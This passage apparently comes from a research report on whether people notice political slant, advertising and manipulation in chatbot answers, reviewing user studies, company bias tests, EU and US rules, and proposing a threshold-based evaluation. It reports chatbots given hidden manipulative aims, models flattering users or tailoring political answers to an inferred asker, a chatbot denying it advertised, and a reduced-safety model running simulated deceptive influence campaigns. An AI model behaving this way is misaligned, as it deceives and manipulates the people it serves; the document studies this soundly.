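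About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the adverts, often telling it to stop. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. A suspicious chatbot user, unlike a newspaper reader, can question the source directly, but the reply may be no more reliable than the advert.

### What people take for ordinary assistance

The participant who trusted Coursera's name had an innocent explanation for seeing it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined such explanations in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, using interviews with 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two replies to the same request, only one of which contained a manipulative pattern. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

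| Pattern | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Promoting brands without being asked | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a qualified professional | 29 of 34 |
| Padding an answer to prolong the conversation | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |

Most participants also objected to a politically slanted answer that distorted election deadlines. The paper reports in one place that participants recognised 83% of patterns and in another that they recognised about 7.5 out of 11 (68%), so the differences between patterns are more informative than the overall figure.

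Participants often missed a pattern when it looked like normal chatbot behavior. They mistook padding for thoroughness and compliments for politeness. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for giving up medication, and a participant called the reply "heart-warming". After reading the more cautious alternative, the same participant felt deceived. Some missed a pattern because they were focused on whether the answer solved the problem.

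In the brand scenario, the user asked which colour of light helps people sleep, and the chatbot added a list of lamps with prices. The list was easy to recognise as advertising because nobody had asked for lamps. In the bookshop, people had asked for recommendations, so a chatbot that warmly recommended a book was doing what it was supposed to do. This may be one reason why 91% recognised the promotion of lamps, while only 22.3% reported bias when the bookshop chatbot was actively persuasive.

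The studies' methods differed too. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, and they knew the study was about manipulation because the interviewer kept asking about it. To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers could have the same chatbot promote the same lamp to people who had asked for a product and to people who had asked only about sleep.

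These interviews are some of the more direct evidence that people's ideas of what is ordinary affect what they notice, but they provide little evidence about communities. The researchers inferred participants' expectations from their explanations and did not ask what participants' friends or colleagues considered normal. Some expectations came from personal experience. One participant was suspicious of the lamps because a chatbot had previously given that participant "random Amazon links".

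Some participants recognised a pattern but did not mind it. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A participant with this view might answer no if asked whether the chatbot was biased, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they had not noticed the pattern.

### How far the results apply to politics

The tactics probably carry over best from books to policies. A chatbot can undersell either one without saying anything false, by describing it briefly and adding a caveat. Someone who asks whether a rent cap is a good idea is asking for a recommendation, much like the bookshop's customers, so an answer that favours one side may seem helpful.

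The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to political topics. Most people have no settled opinion about a novel they have just heard of, and they lose almost nothing by switching to a similar one. Opinions about rent control or abortion are harder to change. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the same abilities could be used for political targeting, but their experiment did not test this.

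The bookshop experiment also had no opposed audience. Nobody sees a recommendation for a detective story as an attack on their side, so the experiment cannot show whether people are less likely to notice slant they agree with. In political disputes, opponents may point out a slant that supporters missed, and supporters may then hear about it. No group has a similar reason to expose the promotion of a randomly chosen book. One of Shi and colleagues' participants, who objected to the election answer, said that someone on the other side would "be happy and believe it". This is only the participant's guess, but it fits the experiments in which people saw less bias in sources that agreed with them.

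Researchers could compare aligned and opposed audiences in a shopping setting by using brands that people already love or dislike. If a phone maker's fans were worse than its critics at telling promotion from neutral advice about its phones, prior beliefs would be affecting sensitivity even though political party played no role. Brands can also be part of a group's identity, so this comparison would not fully separate the effects of beliefs from those of norms.

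### When adverts become normal

Expectations about chatbots may be changing. Tang and Shin report that Microsoft began showing adverts in its chatbot in 2023 and that Google and OpenAI have since experimented with them. In May 2026, when their article appeared, OpenAI was introducing adverts in ChatGPT but said they would not alter its answers. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, however, the adverts were part of the answers.

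Salvi and colleagues expect more people to notice promotion as they learn that AI systems can try to persuade them. People might learn to recognise particular signs, such as a suspiciously flat description of every alternative, which would raise their sensitivity. Or they might become suspicious of any brand name, which would only lower their criterion for calling an answer promotional and lead them to flag neutral answers too.

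Promotion could also become less noticeable as people get used to it. Nearly all of Tang and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT before, and the researchers think that many detected the adverts because the chatbot behaved differently from it. One participant found the adverts obvious "because most LLMs do not do that", a clue that would disappear once most chatbots carried adverts. One of Shi and colleagues' interviewees already took promotion for granted, saying that "everyone expects this to be part of the business model".

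Sponsored results at the top of a search page, the most familiar form of promotion, had the lowest detection score in the bookshop. But the search page barely affected people's choices and gave them little to notice, so the low score doesn't show that familiarity made them overlook the promotion.

Labelled adverts beside an answer might also lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is impartial. If so, people could become better at recognising ordinary adverts but worse at noticing a slant in the answer itself, including a political one. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot with or without labelled adverts for a few weeks, then showing both groups the same slanted and neutral answers.

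## What current tests of political bias and manipulation measure

AI companies now publish tests of their models' political bias, and some also test whether the models can manipulate people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) both use one AI model to grade another's answers. Manipulation depends on how people react, so two research teams measured changes in people's beliefs instead. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro for Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), and Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026).

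| Test | Material | Who or what judges | Meaning of the score | What people say about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers to about 500 political and cultural questions | GPT-5 | Severity of bias, from 0 to 1 | No readers take part |
| Anthropic | Answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests | Claude | How evenly the model treats the two sides, as a percentage | No readers take part |
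| Akbulut and colleagues | Conversations or information cards, for 10,101 people | The participants, by reporting beliefs and making choices | Change in belief or behaviour compared with people who read the cards | General impressions of the model |
| Shen and colleagues | Conversations with 1,035 people | The participants, by reporting beliefs | Change in belief on a 0–100 scale | How manipulative it seemed, from 1 to 7 |

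No supporters or opponents of a policy read the answers in the two bias tests, so the tests cannot show whether either side would notice a slant.

### How AI graders score political answers

OpenAI's questions cover 100 topics, with five versions of each question. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the most charged conservative version, the user says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military is not making the border safer. OpenAI expects a model's reasoning and coverage to stay the same whichever version it receives.

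The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The answer about the rent cap would lose marks for uneven coverage even though every statement in it was true.

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports scores about 30% lower for GPT-5. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero. Unlike the public's ratings of o3, the score doesn't show whether a model leans left or right, because it combines several kinds of fault in answers to both liberal and conservative questions.

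OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* mentions feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. These sessions could show what different audiences notice, but the published score comes only from the AI grader.

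Anthropic's test of political bias uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. The grader checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to its product), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests to write funny political stories or convince the user of something.

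Comparing pairs of answers can reveal a slant that no individual user could see. But a model that took every user's side with equal skill could also score well, because it would treat the two requests alike. A score of 95% for even-handedness therefore does not mean that 95% of users received a balanced answer. For this reason, Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35%. A low figure is not necessarily a fault, because many of the requests ask for a one-sided essay.

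Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time about whether a pair of responses was even-handed, while human graders doing a similar task agreed 85% of the time. The models could agree because they share assumptions. Some of the disagreement among people may have been carelessness, and some may have come from the differences between audiences that a study of who notices slant would look for. Anthropic could check by grouping its human graders by their politics.

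The AI graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Human readers might make the same mistake, since cautious wording seems to make answers look fairer.

### The grader's own idea of neutral

An AI grader has its own threshold for calling a text slanted, and that threshold may differ for left-leaning and right-leaning texts. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 26 models read the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 news articles and place each article on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). They compared these labels with ratings from Ground News, a news site that combines the verdicts of media-monitoring organisations.

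| Ground News rating | Models gave the same label | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 19.2% | 1.30 |
| Left | 42.4% | 1.00 |
| Centre | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Right | 25.5% | 1.60 |
| Far right | 2% | 1.88 |

The models' labels averaged 0.26 points to the left of the ratings, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They also recognised far-left articles almost ten times as often as far-right ones.

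A reluctance to use extreme labels, combined with a small leftward shift, could explain much of the gap in that last comparison more simply than blindness to the far right. A model can misjudge an article at the end of the scale only by placing it closer to the centre. The average label was about −1.7 for far-left articles and +1.1 for far-right ones, so the models pulled both extremes inwards by about 1.6 points and shifted them left by about 0.3. The percentages are also hit rates without false-alarm rates, so they cannot show whether the models were less sensitive to one extreme than to the other.

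The Ground News ratings are imperfect too. They mostly describe outlets, so a plain report of a court ruling counts as far right if a far-right site published it, and a model that rated the report moderate might be correct. The monitors also have their own idea of where the centre is, so the leftward shift is a difference between their ratings and the models', and this comparison cannot show which are right.

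A model's political opinions seem to be a poor guide to how it grades, so choosing a grader with moderate opinions may not avoid the problem. Sakhawat and colleagues found no significant relationship between models' answers to economic questions in political quizzes and their errors on economic news. Nearly all the models gave left-leaning quiz answers, yet they rated neutral articles as left-leaning. A left-leaning person subject to the hostile media effect would tend to see those articles as right-leaning.

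If the graders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests had the same leftward shift, they would penalise some balanced answers as left-leaning and pass some that leaned slightly right. The shift could be smaller in these tests because both companies give their graders detailed criteria instead of only asking them to place a text on a scale.

### Answers that change with the person asking

Many outside audits give a model a political questionnaire and treat its answers as its opinions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether those answers depend on who seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass quiz and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they checked which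 party's survey answers were closer to each model's responses.

In some versions, one sentence before the question identified the asker, for example as a conservative Republican who wanted the model's view. The question and answer options stayed the same.

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
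| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's figure above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

For a conservative Republican, the share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, which compares the full spread of answers, the conservative identity shifted the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive one.

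Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning asker when no identity is given. They asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 of the most partisan questions. The models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time when the asker's identity was not stated, 87% when the asker was identified as a progressive, and 19% when the asker was identified as a conservative. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of their descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic.

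Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models' accounts of what an asker wants may not reflect what produces their answers. They also point out that the models leaning furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker. This pattern fits accommodation to the asker, but it would also appear if the conservative identity brought all the models to roughly the same position, since those starting further left would have further to move. With only six models, the correlation adds little. The change in the answers is much firmer evidence, because the researchers varied only the asker's identity.

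An audit whose prompts don't state the user's politics would show these models as left-leaning, but a user who said they were conservative might get mostly conservative answers. People's reactions to chatbots that agree with them suggest that this user would be less likely to object to those answers. The audit would not reflect either the slant of the answers this user gets or their chance of noticing it.

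Shifts this large are probably uncommon in ordinary use. Few people state their party before asking a question, and the models in this study had to choose from fixed options. Memory moved ChatGPT's written answers about the 2026 midterms only very slightly towards the user's party.

### Measuring manipulation with people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and could act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money.

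The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both chat groups. In one group, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how much people changed (its efficacy). People did not consistently change more when the model used these tactics more often, so counting tactics in transcripts is a poor substitute for testing people.

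The comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side, so the efficacy score measures how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. If the cards moved people by five points and the chatbot moved them by eight, the score would be three points, even if a neutral account would have moved nobody. Because no group saw neutral material, the design also can't measure a false-alarm rate, meaning how often participants suspect bias in neutral material. Without that rate, it is hard to tell whether any suspicions they report are a response to the slant.

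Results varied between countries and between subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues warn that findings from one region may not apply elsewhere. Different community norms could be one of many reasons for this variation.

Shen and colleagues studied everyday advice with 1,035 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and then rated the statement again. The investing statement was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

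The researchers randomly assigned people to six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on the chatbot) or meant to benefit people, and two had none. Half of the six versions used the participant's personal profile. Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points in one direction or the other. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

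Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. Detecting manipulative language is still a legitimate aim, but these methods could not identify whose beliefs had changed.

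Four AI models did better when asked to predict each participant's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes. Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

The predictions were less useful than these correlations suggest. GPT-4o, among the best of the four, missed by 14.3 points on average, and Llama 3.1 missed by 16.6 when it wasn't given the personal details. The average change was 15.7 points, so guessing that nobody would change their mind would have missed by the same amount. The predictions partly identified who would move more, but they were little better than that simple guess at estimating how far anyone would move.

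After the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the chatbot had been and whether it was pushing them towards a harmful or beneficial decision. The paper's main analyses use changes in belief, not these ratings, but researchers could use this kind of data to study noticing as well as influence. Ratings of the two chatbots without a hidden aim could give a false-alarm rate, and participants' initial ratings could separate those who already agreed with the hidden aim from those who did not.

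Developers also use AI models to stand in for people. To reach Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and to manipulate beliefs over the long term without the target's awareness. In a test of this ability, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran campaigns on simulated social media. Its median scores were 29.5 out of 32 for discouraging a candidate's voters and 28.5 for inflaming social divisions.

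Those scores were in the range Anthropic associates with the threshold, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model had reached roughly the highest scores the test could measure, and Claude had played the people it was trying to influence. Nobody has shown that simulated people's reports of being unaware match those of real people, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that models cannot yet predict even belief change very accurately.

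### In defence of tests that ignore noticing

It makes sense to test a model's output for slant without also testing whether anyone notices it. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in how manipulation works from the harm in its results. They argue that trying to get around someone's ability to reason is wrong in itself, even if the attempt fails. Similarly, deliberately leaving the case against a rent cap out of an answer would be unfair to the reader, whether or not she noticed the omission or changed her vote.

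A test based on readers' complaints could also miss the worst cases, because few readers would complain about a one-sided answer in a community that takes that side for granted. A developer who tried only to reduce complaints might even make slant harder to see, as concealment did in the bookshop experiment.

Text-only tests are also practical. A developer can run all 1,350 of Anthropic's pairs on every new model before release, whereas Akbulut and colleagues needed thousands of participants to study one model. The results are also fairly stable. When Sakhawat and colleagues gave each model the same political quizzes ten times, differences between models accounted for at least about 90% of the variation in scores. A company that changes its training can therefore check whether the output changed without having to rule out the possibility that it recruited more suspicious readers.

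This is a strong reason to test the text, but not to treat a text score as a measure of influence, because neither the number of tactics nor the manipulation detectors predicted well how much people changed. Repeating a test also doesn't make its standard of fairness any less open to dispute. To learn which audiences would miss a slant, a developer still has to show them the answers.

### Awareness in European law and neutrality in American rules

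The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on results. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, only if those techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

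Testing the legal condition that a system changed someone's decision requires a comparison with a control group. But researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to test for it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count smaller changes in belief and behaviour as a sign of risk, so a high score on their test would not by itself show that a system was illegal.

Awareness matters most for subliminal techniques, which the Act's preamble describes as including sounds and images that people cannot perceive. The arguments missing from the rent answer are not subliminal in this sense, because any reader who knew them could see that they were absent. For manipulative and deceptive techniques, the preamble covers both people who are unaware of the technique and people who are aware of it but cannot resist it, so a company could not escape the ban merely by showing that users had noticed. This fits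 the evidence that people can call a chatbot biased and still move towards its position.

The article refers to the awareness of "a person" and to effects on a person or group, but it gives no rule for a technique that opponents of a policy notice and supporters miss. Most ordinary political slant probably falls outside the ban. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's freedom to decide. Significant harm would also be hard to show for a mildly one-sided answer about rent.

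In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires models that the federal government buys to be nonpartisan. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* cites a Reuters report from December 2025 that companies would have to measure political bias to sell AI to the government.

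The order's exception for judgments that users can readily see assumes that disclosure makes people aware of a slant. In the bookshop experiment, labels did this only partly. The order's idea of neutrality is also disputed between the parties, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, a description that many Democrats would reject.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that no neutral point exists on the political spectrum, because a moderate opinion is still a political position. Even if both parties agreed on a definition, results would depend on the test, so a company free to choose its own measure could report different results for the same model. GPT-5 had lower bias scores than its predecessors on OpenAI's test, but ranked behind four of the other five models on Anthropic's. In Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, GPT-5 resembled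 Democrats on most of the partisan questions, but on only about 15% of them when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

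## An evaluation that measures influence and noticing together

Companies test whether their models' answers are slanted, and researchers test whether slanted answers change people's minds. Few studies measure how strong a slant must be before a particular audience notices it, or how far it has moved that audience by then. Researchers could measure both by combining methods they already use separately, mainly one from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a stimulus relates to what people perceive. All the rent cap numbers below are invented except the sample sizes, which follow from standard formulas.

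An evaluation should measure influence and noticing in the same study because neither reliably predicts the other. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, when a chatbot flattered participants or agreed with them too readily, participants flagged only 4% of those turns and followed 77% of the steered recommendations. When it implied that it had human feelings or experiences, they flagged 14% of those turns but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations. People who were harder to fool with misinformation flagged more turns but followed about as many recommendations as everyone else.

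### Writing answers at several strengths

The researchers would start with a neutral answer about the rent cap that makes ten points of similar length, five for the cap and five against. Replacing one point against the cap with one in favour moves the answer one step, to six points for and four against. At step five, all ten points favour the cap. Five steps in the other direction end with all ten points against it, which makes eleven answers in all. The chatbot's original answer, with three paragraphs for the cap and one sentence against, would be at about step four.

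Every statement in the answers should be true. The tone should stay the same across answers, because cautious wording can make an answer seem fairer than it is. The researchers should also write several versions of each answer, using different points in each, so that one striking argument doesn't decide the result.

Steps designed to be equal may not seem equal to readers. Removing the last opposing point is probably more noticeable than removing the first. A separate group, half supporters and half opponents, could compare the answers in pairs, as raters did in the survey of 24 language models. If these readers cannot put the answers from two neighbouring steps in the right order, the researchers should rewrite those answers.

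Fixed answers let researchers control the slant, but they leave out the back-and-forth of a conversation, which may be more persuasive. A second round could use a live chatbot told to keep to a given mix of points, and people would have to check whether it did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had human coders do this, and the coders' judgments matched the intended tactics substantially but not perfectly.

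### Recruiting readers and measuring influence

A few weeks beforehand, the researchers would ask people in several communities what they think of the cap, then recruit supporters, opponents and people with no firm view. Each person would read one randomly chosen answer, which could lean either way. A supporter would be an aligned reader if her answer favoured the cap and an opposed reader if it argued against it. Both audiences would therefore include supporters and opponents, so a difference between the audiences could not arise just because supporters know more about housing, for example.

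Participants would rate their support for the cap from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Shen and colleagues chose a continuous scale because it picks up small shifts and answers are less likely to bunch at the ends than on a scale with a few fixed options. The researchers should also record a choice that costs something, as in the bookshop experiment, which offered people a dollar in place of their book. Here, participants could divide a small bonus between a group campaigning for the cap and one campaigning against it.

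Influence is the average change in opinion among people who read a slanted answer minus the average change among similar people who read the neutral one. This subtraction is needed because neutral information can change opinions too, as the neutral chatbot did in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

### Three ways to ask what people noticed

After the second opinion rating, the researchers would ask participants what they had noticed, in three stages from vague to specific. Psychologists call this funnel debriefing, and *Behavioral and electrodermal data on implicit nocebo conditioning* gives an example from an experiment with electric shocks. When participants were first asked an open question about what the study was about, only 15% suspected some kind of conditioning. The experimenters then asked whether the pictures on the screen had predicted the strength of the shocks, and finally named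 particular patterns.

Asking an open question, such as "What did you think of the answer?", shows who mentions the slant unprompted. This is closest to ordinary use, but few people may mention it. In *The truth-default and video clips* (2020), Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore asked people to list their thoughts after watching a lecture, a political speech or a news report. They found few signs of disbelief except after an over-the-top satirical report.

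Someone who says nothing about a slant may still have noticed it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered participants' responses, then asked those who had noticed but said nothing why they had kept quiet. The options included hesitating to speak up, not caring, and assuming that the change was part of the experiment. Readers of a slanted answer could have similar reasons for not mentioning it.

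Evaluators ask everyone directly whether the answer favoured one side and, if so, which. They ask separately whether it was fair. Because readers name the side, the neutral answer also gives two false-alarm rates: the share of committed readers who think it favours their own side, and the share who think it favours the other side. The first is the right comparison for aligned readers and the second for opposed readers.

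In a **forced choice**, the reader sees a slanted answer beside the neutral one and must say which favours the cap more. Readers can't answer "neither", so a general reluctance to call things slanted matters much less. If readers can tell the answers apart with a sensitivity (d') of 1, they should choose correctly about 76% of the time.

The researchers should then ask which of the two answers is more even-handed. Supporters might correctly say that the slanted answer favours the cap more, yet still choose it as more even-handed. They would have noticed the difference but disagreed about what counts as even-handed, so training them to spot slant would probably do little good.

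The forced choice measures what readers can recognise with help, because the neutral answer shows them what the slanted one left out. The researchers could record how much help each person needed. *People solve rebuses unwittingly* recorded this for pairs of pictures whose French names combined to make a word, such as a worm (*ver*) and a nest (*nid*) for varnish (*vernis*). Participants scored 0 if they gave an example of the trick at the first open question, and 8 if they could not solve a pair even after an explanation.

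### How the questions themselves raise suspicion

Levine (2021) argues in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that asking people about honesty brings deception to mind. Without such a prompt they rarely think of it, and participants in psychology experiments almost never suspect that a fellow participant is an actor. Suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging true statements. The two effects roughly cancel out, so in signal detection terms suspicion mostly changes the criterion.

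The direct question will probably have the same effect, so readers of the neutral answer must get the same questions. Any suspicion that the questions create will then appear in the false-alarm rate. Readers must give their second opinion rating before they see the questions, because the questions might change their opinions as well.

For a random subset of people, however, the researchers should reverse that order and ask about slant before the second rating. If slanted answers influence this subset less, prompting people to look for slant protects them. This avoids the misleading comparison between people who happened to notice the slant and people who didn't. The order has to vary between people. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's persuasiveness ratings dropped after participants learned something about how it worked, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session,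 so the researchers could not separate the effect of the disclosure from that of the order.

Participants might also guess the purpose of the study and give the opinions they think the researchers want. *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026) cites work by Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, who told people the hypotheses of several experiments, with over 12,000 participants in all, and found that this did not change the results. Their finding applies better to opinions than to noticing, because someone who knows that a study is about slant will look for it.

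Sher and Winkielman (2014) warn that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of awareness, which often lack reliability, relevance, immediacy or sensitivity. Asking right after people read the answer makes the measure more immediate, and asking which way the answer leaned makes it more relevant than asking whether the chatbot was "manipulative". The forced choice gives people the best chance to show what they can perceive.

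### Estimating the notice threshold

An audience's notice threshold can now have an exact definition: the strength of slant at which its sensitivity reaches 1. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, define visual thresholds in this way and describe how sensitivity grows with the strength of a signal. With s for the number of steps of slant and T for the threshold, their curve is:

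d'(s) = 5xᵍ / √(24 + x²ᵍ), where x = s / T

The exponent g sets how steeply sensitivity rises, and 5 is the maximum that the curve approaches for very strong signals. At the threshold, x is 1, so d' is 5/√25 = 1.

A second formula connects sensitivity to what people say:

share who call the answer slanted = Φ(d'(s) − k), where k = z(1 − false-alarm rate)

Φ is the inverse of z and converts a point on the bell curve back into a percentage. Both k and c measure the criterion, but k measures it from the peak of the neutral curve.

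In the invented example, 30% of committed readers say the neutral answer favours the other side, and 10% say it favours their own. The opposed audience's threshold is 1.5 steps, the aligned audience's is 3.5, and g is 1 for both. The shares below count only readers who name the correct direction.

| Steps of slant | Opposed: d' | Opposed: say it is slanted | Aligned: d' | Aligned: say it is slanted |
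|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 56% | 0.29 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 78% | 0.58 | 24% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 91% | 0.86 | 34% |
| 4 | 2.39 | 97% | 1.14 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.81 | 99% | 1.40 | 55% |

In a real study, researchers would know the percentages and have to estimate the thresholds. They would fit the curve by maximum likelihood, in which a computer tries many combinations of threshold, steepness and criterion and keeps the one that would make the observed answers most probable. *The psychometric function* (2001) describes this method and ways to check how well the curve fits. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* fitted the same kind of curve to judgments of faces that changed in graded steps, so the method is not limited to simple visual patterns.

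Defining the threshold by sensitivity (d') gives a gap of 2 steps between opposed and aligned readers. A simpler rule, which sets the threshold where half the audience calls the answer slanted, would put it at 0.8 steps for opposed readers and 4.5 for aligned readers, a gap of 3.7 steps. The gap grows entirely because opposed readers are more ready to say that an answer favours the other side.

Some participants will skim the answer and miss even the strongest slant. Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, allow for errors unrelated to the stimulus by letting the top of the curve fall below 100%. Without this allowance, careless readers could make an audience's threshold look higher than it is.

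Combining people with different criteria also makes the group look less sensitive to slant than its typical member, as when some readers call everything slanted and others call nothing slanted. To correct for this, the researchers need several judgments from each person. After the main questions, participants could judge a few more answers with varying degrees of slant, though by then they would be looking for it.

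If an audience's d' stays below 1 through step five, the researchers should report its threshold as more than five steps rather than extend the curve to estimate a figure.

### How much influence occurs before people notice

Suppose each step of slant moves opinion by 2 points on the 100-point scale. The opposed audience has moved 3 points at its threshold of 1.5 steps, and the aligned audience has moved 7 points at its threshold of 3.5 steps. A developer who relied on each audience to recognise slant would therefore tolerate more than twice as much influence on the aligned one.

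The figures of 3 and 7 points are averages for the whole audience at a given strength of slant, including people who noticed it. At the threshold, 39% of aligned readers and 68% of opposed readers would call the answer slanted, so the figures do not measure how far people moved without noticing.

The answer changes if aligned readers have little room to move. Suppose half of them start at 80 and half at 97. At the threshold, the first half move 7 points but the second half can move only 3, so the average is 5. If all of them start at 97, the average is 3, the same as for the opposed audience. The two audiences would then look equally exposed if we measured only influence, although the aligned audience misses more than twice as much slant.

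Fisher and colleagues suspected a ceiling of this kind. On conservative causes, Republicans who used the conservative chatbot showed no statistically significant shift compared with Republicans who used the neutral one, probably because they already agreed strongly with the conservative position.

A ceiling can mean that the AI's answer could not increase support any further, or only that the scale cannot measure the increase. A supporter at 97 might still become more certain, give more to the campaign or favour a stricter cap. The researchers could measure these outcomes too, or replace "Do you support the cap?" with a question on which supporters disagree, such as how low the cap should be.

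The two audiences may also respond differently to each step. If a step moved opposed readers by 3 points and aligned readers by 1, the influence at the threshold would be 4.5 points for opposed readers and 3.5 for aligned readers, which reverses the order. The researchers should therefore publish the threshold and the effect of each step separately, as well as their product.

### How many people the study needs

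Suppose 30% of one audience and 20% of another notice a slant. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

Most of the chatbot experiments have much smaller groups. Fisher and colleagues had about 47 people for each combination of party and slanted chatbot, enough to detect a difference of roughly 29 percentage points. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had even smaller groups. The bookshop experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* is an exception, with about 400 people per group.

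Three audiences at five strengths make 15 groups, and committed and uncommitted readers of the neutral answer make two more. With 290 people in each, the study needs 4,930 people for one topic in one community, or nearly 20,000 for four communities. This is expensive, but Akbulut and colleagues recruited about 10,000 people to study manipulation by one model.

Small changes in opinion are even harder to detect than differences in noticing. Among Shen and colleagues' participants, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups would take about 1,900 people in each. A short fixed answer might produce less variation than their conversations did, but 290 people would probably still be too few.

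Testing several strengths largely solves this problem, because the researchers can fit one line through all the results. With 290 people at each of six strengths, including neutral, they could estimate the effect of each one-step increase in strength to within about 0.6 points. The estimated influence on the aligned audience at its threshold would be 7 points, give or take about 2, and the influence on the opposed audience at its threshold would be 3, give or take about 1. Uncertainty about the thresholds would widen both ranges.

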